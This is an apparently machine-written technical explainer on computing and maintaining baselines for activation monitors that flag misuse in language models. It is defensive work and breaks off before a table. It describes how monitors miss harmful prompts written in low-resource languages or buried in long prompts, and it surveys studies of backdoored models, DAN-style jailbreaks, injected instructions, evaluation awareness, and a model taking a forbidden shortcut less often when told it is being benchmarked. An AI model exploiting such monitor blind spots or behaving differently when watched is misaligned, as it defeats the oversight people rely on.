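# Establishing normal baselines for model internal states across tasks, users and model updates

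## What a baseline of internal states is and what can move it

A large language model converts text into lists of numbers and transforms them in stages until it can produce the next word. An activation monitor is a small program that reads some of these intermediate numbers while the model runs and raises an alarm when they look abnormal, for instance when they resemble the numbers produced by requests for help with a cyberattack. To do this, the monitor needs a stored description of what is normal, called its baseline. Engineers compute the baseline by running prompts they trust through the current model, but the prompts the model receives and the model itself later change.

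Developers already use such monitors or have tried them on live traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists "activation classifiers" among the safeguards for two models in that family, Sol and Terra. These classifiers cover sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still generating it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a monitor on the internal activations of its Claude models that uses little compute, screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reports only a month of shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. At Google, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the misuse monitors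 the company has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

### One prompt followed through a model

When the open model Qwen3-14B receives the prompt "How do I pick a lock?", it first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt might become seven tokens, the last being the question mark. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of 5,120 numbers, and passes the vectors through 40 layers. Each layer computes an update for every vector and adds it to that vector. Researchers call the resulting running sum at each position the residual stream. Part of each update comes from attention, an operation that carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at the question mark comes to contain information about picking and locks.

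An activation, or hidden state, is the vector at one layer and one token position. The lock prompt yields 7 × 40 = 280 of them, about 1.4 million numbers, and a monitor's designer has to choose which to use. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compares the layers of Qwen3-14B at the last input token. Kramár and colleagues used every token at one middle layer of Gemini, and Cunningham and colleagues concatenated the activations from all layers of Claude. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a monitor that uses only positions inside the prompt, so its score is available before the model generates any tokens. A baseline is specific to the activations it was computed from, so an average taken at layer 18 can't be used as the baseline for layer 32.

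### Two monitors that need a baseline

A distance score needs only normal data, so nobody has to decide in advance what misbehaviour looks like. An engineer runs a reference set of trusted prompts through the model, records the activation for each one at the chosen layer and position, and stores the mean μ. The simplest score for a new prompt with activation *h* is the length of *h* − μ. Better versions divide by the spread of the reference activations in each direction, so that a departure counts for more where normal prompts hardly vary. The drawback is that a high score shows only that a prompt is unusual, and a harmless request for a sonnet in Welsh may well score higher than a request for malware.

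To train a probe, an engineer collects activations from prompts labeled as having or lacking some property, such as harmful intent. The engineer then fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the activation, is high for one group and low for the other. This score measures the activation's position along a single direction. If something adds a vector *v* to the activation, the score changes by *w*·*v*, which is zero when *v* is at right angles to *w*, however long *v* is, though the same *v* could double the distance score.

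Labels do not free the probe from needing a baseline, because someone still has to decide which scores are high enough to act on. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, describe the arrangement they study: the deployer sets a threshold once, so that the probe flags 1% of harmless prompts, and then freezes it. With 1,000 harmless prompts this means sorting their scores and placing the threshold at the tenth highest. From then on any prompt that scores at or above it raises an alarm. The baseline here is the distribution of harmless scores, of which the deployed system keeps a single number. (A distance score gets its threshold in the same way.)

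### Alarm rates and rare events

At a given threshold, a monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, and its true-positive rate is the share of inputs with the targeted property that it flags. Raising the threshold never increases either rate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking.

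Shifting every score by the same amount can change which prompts a monitor flags without changing its AUROC. Suppose two harmful prompts score 5 and 3, and three harmless ones score 4, 2 and 1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. With a threshold of 4.5, the monitor flags one harmful prompt and no harmless ones. Adding 2 to every score leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but the monitor then flags both harmful prompts and one of the three harmless ones. Subtracting 2 from the original scores also leaves the AUROC unchanged, but the monitor flags nothing.

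Shire and Kim say that a guardrail "fails closed" when the share of harmless prompts it flags at least doubles, and "fails open" when that share falls to half or less. In their largest case, a model update raised that share from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of their main comparisons. Even when nothing has shifted, AUROC can make a monitor look better than it is, because most of the curve lies at false-positive rates too high for any service to tolerate. For that reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, measured the area only between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

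Low false-positive rates matter because misuse is rare. If a service receives one million prompts a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, it gets 100 harmful prompts and 999,900 harmless ones. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate and a 40% true-positive rate would catch 40 of the harmful prompts and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so reviewers would check about 250 alarms for each harmful prompt caught. Catching all 100 harmful prompts would only reduce this to about 100 alarms, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% and still catching 40 would reduce it to 26. The assumed rate of misuse is realistic, at least to an order of magnitude. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy, though that figure counts violations in one category, not harmful prompts.

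Anthropic points out that a developer can accept more false positives from a first-stage monitor when its alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal. In the shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal. On a million exchanges, that would be about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals.

Rarity also makes it very hard to tell from the number of alarms alone that a monitor has stopped working. Suppose the true-positive rate of the monitor in the example drops from 40% to zero while its false-positive rate stays at 1%. The daily count of alarms falls from about 10,040 to 10,000. That drop is too small to notice, because chance alone moves the count by about 100 from one day to the next (one standard deviation, if the prompts are independent). A doubled false-positive rate would be easy to notice, because it would add 10,000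 alarms a day.

### Three sources of movement

A baseline goes out of date when the inputs, the text around them, or the model changes. To a first approximation, each change adds a vector *v* to the activations. The monitor raises false alarms if *v* moves harmless prompts up along the probe's direction, and misses harmful prompts if *v* moves them down. A distance score responds to movement in far more directions than a probe does, so harmless changes trigger it more easily.

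A change of task alone can move the baseline. Sahoo and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks and found that a linear probe at layer 32 could tell the benchmarks apart with 100% accuracy. They attribute this entirely to format, because accuracy fell to chance once they subtracted from the activations whatever the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the response length could predict. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each benchmark stood for one type of reasoning, so subtracting the benchmark's identity also removed any linear trace of the reasoning type. Whatever the cause, harmless questions from the three sources sit in three separate regions, and a reference set drawn from one makes the other two look abnormal. Pooling the three can also mislead, since their common mean may fall in the empty space between the regions,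 where an abnormal activation would get a low distance score.

Changing the language of a prompt can hide misuse. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, computed the average displacement between safe and harmful English prompts, then measured how much of it reappears when the prompts are in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. The share was under 10% in nearly all combinations of language and model, and negative in several; the exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 27%. Probes trained on English often gave harmful Hausa and Twi prompts a low probability of being unsafe, so a threshold set on English prompts would miss many of them. Long prompts can also hide misuse. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe which averages over all tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of attacks buried in very long prompts.

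Internal states also vary between users, mostly because of how they write. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that probes on a small Llama model distinguished two gender-associated styles of wording with a score of 0.988, where chance is about 0.50. They scored only 0.717 on the gender of the name signed at the end of the prompt. Probes may recover a user's traits from wording alone, so their success doesn't establish that the model keeps a profile of its user. Earlier work on Llama-2-Chat-13B inferred such a profile from probes that recovered age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with scores of 0.91 to 0.98, but *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that a classifier given only the surface wording of the same conversations does almost as well, at 0.92 to 0.98. Differences in wording can still concentrate false positives on some users. An overall false-positive rate of 1% could mean 0.5%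 for 90% of users and 5.5% for the rest.

The wrapping is text that the user never typed. It includes the system prompt, which contains instructions that the operator places before the conversation, and the chat template, which uses fixed markers to show whose turn it is. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, ran 100 queries through 17 models under 20 system prompts and compared each layer's activations with those from the bare query. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment, which runs from 0 to 1, and counted a layer as altered when its score fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts altered 50.3% of layers on average and formatting instructions altered 44.5%, but safety instructions altered only 7.3%.

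Anyone who edits safety instructions should still check the monitor, despite the last figure. Centered kernel alignment subtracts the average activation before comparing, so it misses a constant shift across all tokens, which can carry scores over a fixed threshold. Usama and Chang's own probes did detect the effect of a system prompt, identifying its category from the difference it made to the activations with at least 85% accuracy at every layer and 97.8% on average, against 21% by chance.

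A chat template can also change which token the monitor reads. In the lock example the last token was the question mark, but in a chat product it is usually part of the markers that open the assistant's turn. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) takes its activations from that part of the prompt and notes that the exact position depends on the model's template. If an engineer edits the template, the monitor may compare activations from one kind of token with a baseline recorded on another.

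Changes to the model can also move the baseline. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, changes the weights that produce every activation. Compression, such as storing the weights at lower precision, introduces small errors that later layers can amplify. In both cases the same prompt now yields a different vector, while *w*, μ and the threshold stay the same. A new model may not fit the old baseline at all. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 3,584 numbers per activation and Qwen3-14B has 5,120, so a probe built for one cannot compute a score on the other. That failure is obvious, but when an update leaves the activation size unchanged, the old probe still returns plausible scores. The deployer, who in Shire and Kim's setting did not choose the date of the update, may go on believing that the alarm rate is 1%.

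The things that move a baseline tend to change together, because a new release often brings a new template and attracts new uses. In Shire and Kim's experiment, for example, frozen thresholds failed much more often in one group of updates than in the other, but the groups also differed in how the prompts were formatted, so Shire and Kim do not attribute the gap to the kind of update.

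## Recording a reference set and scoring distance from it

To build a distance score, an engineer first has to choose which activations to record and which prompts to trust as the reference set, and then choose a formula. The formula is the easiest to change later. Applying a new one to saved activations takes minutes, whereas a new layer or a new set of prompts means running the model again.

### Which activations to record

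The most informative layer differs from model to model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, fitted a distribution to ordinary English sentences at every layer of three small language models. They checked how often an unacceptable sentence scored as more unusual than a nearly identical acceptable one. Accuracy peaked at layer 9 of 12 in BERT, layer 11 in RoBERTa and layer 6 in XLNet, and fell sharply at the last layer of all three. In the lowest layers the score mostly tracked how rare the words were, so a baseline recorded there would tend to flag a harmless question about an obscure disease.

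The best layer to monitor varies just as much in larger chat models. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) fine-tuned 14 copies of each of four models, giving every copy a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The layer that best separated triggered prompts from clean ones ranged from layer 3 to layer 45, depending on the model and the backdoor. Monitoring only the third layer from the end worked well on Gemma-2-9B. On Qwen2.5-7B, it missed more than 5% of triggered prompts for 6 of the 14 backdoors, and 70% for one of them. A score that combined all layers never missed more than 7% on either model.

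Combining layers also has drawbacks. On Llama-3-8B, the combined score missed 30% of the triggered prompts for one backdoor, while the single layer missed 0.5%, probably because layers that carried little sign of the backdoor diluted the signal. The combined score's average false-positive rate was also higher on all four models, by up to 4.9 percentage points. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of misbehavior to expect should still record every layer, since it is easy to ignore some later.

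The internal state is usually read at the last token of the prompt, where attention has gathered information from the whole prompt. Averaging over all tokens makes the score less sensitive to the template's final marker, but it dilutes local changes. If 20 tokens out of 2,000 move by 10 units, the average moves by only 0.1. Averages also vary more over short prompts than over long ones, so a baseline that pools all lengths tends to flag short prompts.

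Scores from the last token and scores averaged over tokens can give different results for the same model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary chat in six open models. In Nemotron3-49B, last-token scores separated the two fairly well in the earliest layers (AUROC about 0.8) but hardly at all in later ones. Scores averaged over tokens also separated them in the middle layers. Storing both readings takes only twice the space.

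A reference set can also record the differences between neighboring layers' activations instead of the raw activations. Subtracting one layer's activation from the next layer's leaves only the update that the next layer added. A displacement that enters at layer 3 and persists appears in every raw activation from then on, but directly in only one difference. Min and colleagues tried 16 candidate signals on Llama-3-8B, and these differences best separated triggered prompts from clean ones, with an average separation of 2.2 standard deviations. That result comes from one model and one kind of threat, so it is little more than a reason to try differences.

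### Which prompts to trust

A trusted prompt has to be harmless, and the model also has to respond to it normally. In two of the 56 backdoored copies, the model produced the backdoor's behavior even on clean prompts. The baseline therefore included misbehavior as normal, and about 77% of triggered prompts went undetected. Min and colleagues exclude both copies from their main averages because, they argue, a backdoor is supposed to stay hidden on clean prompts. Someone who downloads a model of unknown origin can't exclude such cases, but can read the model's answers to the reference prompts before trusting those prompts.

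The trusted prompts also have to cover what normal users send. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) studied models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. In an earlier version of the dataset, all normal prompts said "Alice", so a detector could succeed just by noticing an unfamiliar name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used sixteen names of each kind. They built the trusted set from four Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions, then tested on twelve other names of each kind and the hardest quarter.

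This design makes the test demanding, but it also shows how a reference set can be unintentionally unbalanced. In a set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. A baseline fitted to the easy questions therefore includes almost no examples of the model's activations when the correct answer is "false".

A general-purpose reference set does not solve the problem. Min and colleagues report that a baseline from generic instructions did not transfer to an email assistant or to questions about code, so they had to calibrate on prompts from each setting.

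The prompts are the most important part of the reference set to keep. After an update, the old activations and scores describe a model that is no longer running, but the engineer can run the stored prompts through the new model, provided nobody has trained it on them. The record should contain the exact token sequence, including the system prompt and template markers, along with the model version, layer, position and numerical precision. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) gives such details for its probes: the last token, read before the final normalization step, with the model running in 16-bit precision and the probe in 32-bit. Storing the activations as well takes little space. At 16 bits per number, the last-token activations from all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B take up about 262 megabytes for 1,000 prompts.

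### Formulas for distance

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation *h* lies from the reference mean μ, in units of the spread that the reference activations show in that direction:

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.8 units from the mean in ordinary distance. The Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for (2, 2) but 8.9 for (2, −2), because the two coordinates usually rise and fall together.

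The formula suits normal activations that form a single cloud, roughly an ellipsoid. If the cloud is Gaussian, a larger distance always means a lower probability density. Li and colleagues note that real activations are sometimes not Gaussian, but they found no significant improvement from mixtures of several Gaussians or other more flexible models. Their data was ordinary English sentences, and a mixture may help more in a service that receives code, email and arithmetic, where normal activations can form separate clouds.

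Estimating the full covariance matrix takes a lot of data. With 4,096 coordinates, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer reference activations than coordinates, the matrix has no inverse, because the activations don't vary at all in some directions. Any movement in those directions would count as infinitely far. About 1,000 sentences were enough for Li and colleagues, but their models had only 768 coordinates, and they used every token, which gave them about 15,000 vectors. Matching that ratio of vectors to coordinates with 4,096 coordinates and one vector per prompt would take about 80,000 prompts.

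Shrinkage makes the matrix usable with less data by blending the sample covariance *S* with a perfectly round cloud:

Σ = (1 − a) S + a m I

where *m* is the average variance of the coordinates, *I* is the identity matrix and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. The blend raises the smallest variances, so no direction gets an almost infinite weight. A method that Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published in 2004 chooses *a* from the data so as to minimize the expected squared error of the estimate. Shrinkage assumes that it does little harm to treat poorly measured directions as more average than they are. That is a real risk here, because Min and colleagues find the clearest anomalies in the coordinates that vary least on clean prompts.

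The diagonal version ignores correlations altogether:

d(h) = √[ Σⱼ ((hⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ)² ]

The sum runs over the coordinates *j*, each with its own mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ. Even 200 prompts give usable estimates of both. But the score treats coordinates as if they varied independently. In the example above, it would assign (2, 2) and (2, −2) the same distance, 2.8. When many coordinates normally move together, it counts their shared movement many times.

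Nearest-neighbor distance drops the assumption of a single cloud. The score is the distance from *h* to its *k*-th closest reference activation, where *k* might be 1 or 10:

d(h) = ‖h − r₍ₖ₎‖

Nearest-neighbor distance works when normal activations fall in several separate regions, because a point in the empty space between them is far from every stored activation. It requires keeping all the reference activations, and it assumes that the regions are about equally dense. If neighbors are typically 1 unit apart among short factual questions and 3 units apart among requests for fiction, a threshold of 2 will flag most of the fiction requests and miss a factual question whose activation is 1.5 units from its nearest neighbor.

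The local outlier factor corrects for this. It first assigns every point a local density ρ, which is one divided by the average distance to its *k* nearest reference activations. It then compares the density at *h* with the density at those neighbors:

LOF(h) = (average of ρ over the k neighbors of h) / ρ(h)

A value near 1 means that the area around *h* is about as dense as the areas around its neighbors, and a value of 3 means that it is about three times sparser. (In the full definition, each distance counts as at least the neighbor's own distance to its *k*-th nearest point, which keeps near-duplicates from producing enormous densities.) The method needs more than *k* reference prompts of each normal kind. If a kind has only three examples, some of their nearest neighbors will be prompts of other kinds, so that kind may look abnormal.

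The choice between these formulas may matter less than their differences suggest. Johnston and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor to the same activations, layer by layer. The two methods nearly always worked well on the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.97 between their results.

### A worked procedure with 200 prompts

Min and colleagues combine the diagonal formula, which can cope with thousands of coordinates, with shrinkage over a few dozen layer scores. For Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, an engineer would carry out these steps:

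1. Run 200 clean prompts through the model and record the activation at the last prompt token, both before the first layer and after every layer. Subtract each activation from the next, so that δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ. Each prompt yields 32 differences.
2. For each difference, compute the mean μₗ and standard deviation σₗ of every coordinate over the 200 prompts. Then score each prompt with the diagonal formula, sₗ = ‖(δₗ − μₗ) / σₗ‖.
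3. Put the layers on a common scale by subtracting each layer's average score and dividing by the standard deviation of its scores. The prompt is now a list *z* of 32 numbers.
4. Estimate the covariance of these lists with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and invert it to get a matrix *P*. The final score is D = √[(z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)], where z̄ is the average list.
5. For each of the 200 prompts, estimate the covariance again from the other 199 and recompute *D*. Place the threshold so that 10% of these scores exceed it.

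In operation, the monitor computes *D* before the model generates its first token. If *D* is over the threshold, the service returns a fixed message instead of an answer. The check adds less than 0.1% to the running time. For one prompt about a payment mentioned in an email, *D* was 3.52, below the threshold of 5.15. Adding a hostile instruction to the email raised *D* to 19.02.

The covariance matrix in step 4 has 528 distinct entries instead of 8.4 million, which is why so few prompts can be enough to estimate it. The matrix is smaller because the procedure discards direction, so two prompts displaced equally far at a layer get the same score for that layer even if the displacements are in different directions. *D* also rises when the layer scores are unusually low, so a prompt whose activations lie very close to the mean can raise an alarm, which cannot happen with an ordinary Mahalanobis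 distance.

### Why many dimensions make a baseline fragile

A shift too small to notice in any one coordinate can multiply the false alarms of a distance score. Consider an idealized model with 4,096 coordinates that vary independently, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of a harmless prompt from the mean is then a sum of 4,096 squares, with an average of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90.5. A threshold near 4,309 flags 1% of harmless prompts.

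Suppose that a new chat template moves every coordinate by 0.2 standard deviations. This adds 4,096 × 0.2², or about 164, to the average squared distance, and roughly 30% of harmless prompts end up over the threshold. With 100 coordinates, the same shift would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to about 2%, and with a single coordinate to only 1.15%. The effect grows with the number of coordinates because the small displacements add up, while the random variation largely averages out. In this model, nearly all normal prompts lie between 62 and 66 units from the mean, so a small increase in distance can put many of them over the threshold.

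Real activations are strongly correlated, so the 30% is only an illustration. If most of the variation happens along 100 directions, a score restricted to those directions may behave more like the 100-coordinate case. But correlation can also make things worse for a full-covariance score, which divides by the spread in every direction. Where the reference prompts barely vary, a tiny shift can amount to many standard deviations.

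### How many prompts a threshold needs

Even when nothing shifts, the sample used to set a threshold limits its accuracy. If the true false-positive rate is *p*, the rate measured on *n* independent prompts has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n]. For a target rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points with 1,000 harmless prompts and 0.14 with 5,000. The table also gives the range that will contain the true rate 95% of the time if the engineer sets the threshold by rank.

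| Harmless prompts | Threshold at | Standard error (percentage points) | True false-positive rate, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2nd highest score | 0.70 | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest score | 0.31 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 5,000 | 50th highest score | 0.14 | 0.7% to 1.3% |

In a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, the range for 1,000 reference prompts is about 5,000 to 17,000 false alarms a day. These figures also assume the reference prompts are independent of each other. A thousand prompts made from 50 templates carry much less information than a thousand unrelated ones.

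Min and colleagues aimed for 10%, which is easier to estimate than 1%, but measured average false-positive rates between 12.5% and 15.7% on the four models. They attribute the excess to the random variation that comes with only 200 prompts. That can't be the whole explanation unless the errors were shared, because random errors would fall on both sides of the target, and 53 of the 56 backdoored copies came out above 10%. (Some sharing is likely, since copies may have had calibration prompts in common.)

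Part of the excess probably comes from step 5, which leaves a prompt out when estimating the covariance of the layer scores but not when computing the means and standard deviations in step 2. Each reference prompt therefore contributes to the means and standard deviations used to score it, which makes it look closer than a new prompt would. If the coordinates are normally distributed, new prompts have squared layer scores about 2% higher on average. With 4,096 independent coordinates, that difference is nearly one standard deviation of the squared score. An engineer can avoid the problem by computing the means, standard deviations and covariances from one set of prompts and setting the threshold from the scores of another.

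### Benchmark prompts and live traffic

None of this arithmetic helps if the reference prompts differ systematically from what users send. Public benchmarks are a convenient source of harmless prompts, but a model may process a test question differently from a real request. Heidari and colleagues found evidence of such a difference in all six models they studied, which had between 7 and 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Averaging the difference in last-token activations across the pairs gave them a direction, which they used to separate real conversations in the WildChat dataset from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in every model.

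Choosing the best of dozens of layers inflates that result, and at several layers the AUROC was below chance. A simpler explanation than awareness of being tested is that benchmark questions are formatted differently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that standard probes labeled more than 94% of deployment prompts written in benchmark format as evaluations, and failed to flag evaluation prompts written in a casual style.

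Benchmark prompts are a biased sample for a baseline under either explanation, but the remedy differs. If the bias comes from format, rewriting the benchmark questions in the style of real users could remove most of it. If the model is responding to being tested, rewriting may not be enough, and the reference set will have to come from real conversations.

An engineer can't find the affected prompts by reading the model's answers. When Heidari and colleagues had another model grade the answers for signs of evaluation awareness, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none, and the grades hardly correlated with the internal signal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

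Screening the reference set with a probe is not reliable yet either. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the best of ten probes read the position just before the model starts to reason and reached a median AUROC of only 0.661 across four benchmarks. One of the weaker probes scored 0.931 on one benchmark but below chance on WildChat, so a probe that does very well on test questions may be useless on chat.

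The problem may be larger in the newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the internal readouts connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Audit scenarios are designed to provoke misbehavior, so the share among everyday benchmark questions could be much lower.

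A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 also suggests that a single sentence can matter. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a programming task saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it tentative. It measured behavior, not activations, but a model computes its behavior from its activations, so some of them must have changed too. A reference set that was close enough to live traffic for one model version may therefore be a poor match for the next.

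The most direct remedy is to sample the reference set from live traffic, if the service's privacy rules allow it. Harmful prompts in the sample do little damage because they are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 5,000 contains 0.5 harmful prompts on average, which moves a threshold set at the 50th highest score by less than one rank. A new service has no traffic to sample, so its engineers might start with public conversations such as WildChat and replace them with live traffic once the service has users.

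## Testing whether the score catches misbehaviour or only unfamiliar inputs

A distance score measures how unfamiliar an activation is, and harmless prompts can be unfamiliar too. Suppose a company computes its baseline from questions about deliveries and refunds, and its users then start asking for help with tax forms. The tax questions may score as high as an attack. A test that compares attacks only with more delivery and refund questions would miss this problem, because the attacks would be the only unfamiliar prompts. The test has to include unfamiliar but harmless prompts, and misbehaviour has to score higher than they do.

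### Models that misbehave on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test of this kind in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They started with eight language models of between 410 million and 12 billion parameters and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions, which gave them 96 "quirky" models. Each copy learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it contained Bob. In the addition questions, for example, Bob's rule accepts a sum only when its first digit is one too high, so the model approves 35 + 21 = 66 and rejects 35 + 21 = 56.

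The reference set contained only Alice prompts, all from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test compared Bob prompts with Alice prompts, all from the hardest quarter. The hard Alice prompts are a useful control because they are unfamiliar but the model still answers them as well as it can. A detector that responded only to difficulty would score both groups equally high and get an AUROC of 0.5.

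Mallen and colleagues kept the number of dimensions small by training a truth probe at every layer and using only its output, which reduced each prompt to one number per layer. Scoring prompts by the Mahalanobis distance of these numbers from the reference set gave an AUROC of 0.95.

A monitor with that AUROC could still be useless in practice. Suppose 99% of the easy Alice prompts score below 5, the hard Alice prompts score between 8 and 10, and the hard Bob prompts score between 11 and 14. The AUROC on the hard prompts is a perfect 1, yet a threshold of 5 flags all of them, honest or not. Mallen and colleagues note that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason.

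The names also gave the answer away: a text search for "Bob" would have beaten the detector.

### The 2025 follow-up

Johnston and colleagues added extra names to remove this shortcut. On Mistral 7B, the added names made a Mahalanobis detector worse or no better on every task except modular addition, and much worse on many tasks. The earlier results had probably depended a good deal on detecting the name.

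Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared many kinds of detector. Some measured distance between raw activations. Others used attribution, estimating how much the model's yes-or-no answer would change if each attention head's output were replaced by its average, and then measured distance between the resulting lists of effects. A third kind estimated how the same replacements would affect a probe trained to predict the model's answer. On Llama, the researchers also tried a sparse autoencoder, which represents an activation as a few active features out of many thousands, and a normalizing flow, which transforms activations to follow a simple known distribution.

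With the local outlier factor, the more elaborate features scored slightly higher than raw activations on Mistral and lower on Llama. On Mistral, it averaged 0.846 on raw activations, 0.850 on attribution effects and 0.852 on effects on the probe. On Llama, the corresponding figures were 0.762, 0.730 and 0.737, and neither the autoencoder nor the flow exceeded 0.737. A probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements reached only 0.642 on Mistral.

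Detectors did better when they could also use the unlabeled test prompts. One such method finds directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones, and it averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Someone reviewing last week's logs can use it, but it can't help with the first incident because it needs a batch of anomalies.

These averages hide a sharp divide between tasks. The table gives the AUROC for each task, averaged over all the detectors.

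| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

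On the five arithmetic tasks, the best detector for each model scored at least 0.976 and usually 1.000. On the other five, Llama's average was 0.50, which is chance. Three of those failures are weak evidence against the detectors, because Llama did not behave differently for the two kinds of name on the test questions about hemispheres, implication and science, so there was no misbehavior to detect.

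Llama misbehaved on the population and sentiment questions, but the detectors missed it. The answers to the population questions were badly unbalanced. Under Alice-like names, "true" was correct for all of the easy questions and none of the hard ones, so the harmless test prompts were also far from normal. This imbalance can't fully explain the failure, because the detectors reached 0.91 on Mistral with the same questions. Sentiment is the clearest failure because it had no such extreme imbalance, switching the name clearly changed the answers, and the average detector did no better than guessing on either model.

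Even when the detectors succeed, they may not be detecting misbehavior. Bob's faulty rule often gives the right answer by accident, so Johnston and colleagues split the test questions by whether Alice and Bob would agree. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.828 where they agreed and 0.790 where they disagreed, so it was no better at flagging wrong answers than at flagging right answers given under Bob-like names. The modular addition results on Mistral count against the defence that the method is meant to catch a bad way of reaching an answer, even when the answer is correct. The model hardly behaved differently for the two kinds of name on that task, yet the detectors still averaged 0.88, presumably because they were responding to the names.

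Johnston and colleagues found that one ratio predicted most of their results: the squared distance between the average Alice activation and the average Bob activation, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A distance score can find a behavior that moves the activation a long way, but it will probably miss one that needs only a small change in a direction that normal prompts also use. Johnston and colleagues conclude that performance on a new task could fall to chance, and that anyone who plans to rely on such a detector should test it on something close to the intended use.

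### Backdoors, jailbreaks and injected instructions

Later experiments replaced the artificial quirks with attacks. Min and colleagues combined the changes between layers into a score, which missed an average of 0.7% of triggered prompts on Gemma-2-9B, 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, 1.3% on Qwen2.5-14B and 4.2% on Llama-3-8B. These averages exclude the two copies that misbehaved on clean prompts.

They then applied the same method to the original models, without backdoors, and tried three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The first appends a string of gibberish found by automated search. The second, known as DAN, tells the model to play an AI without rules. The third is a milder version that asks for help with a creative exercise. As a control, they also sent undisguised harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the monitor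 flagged.

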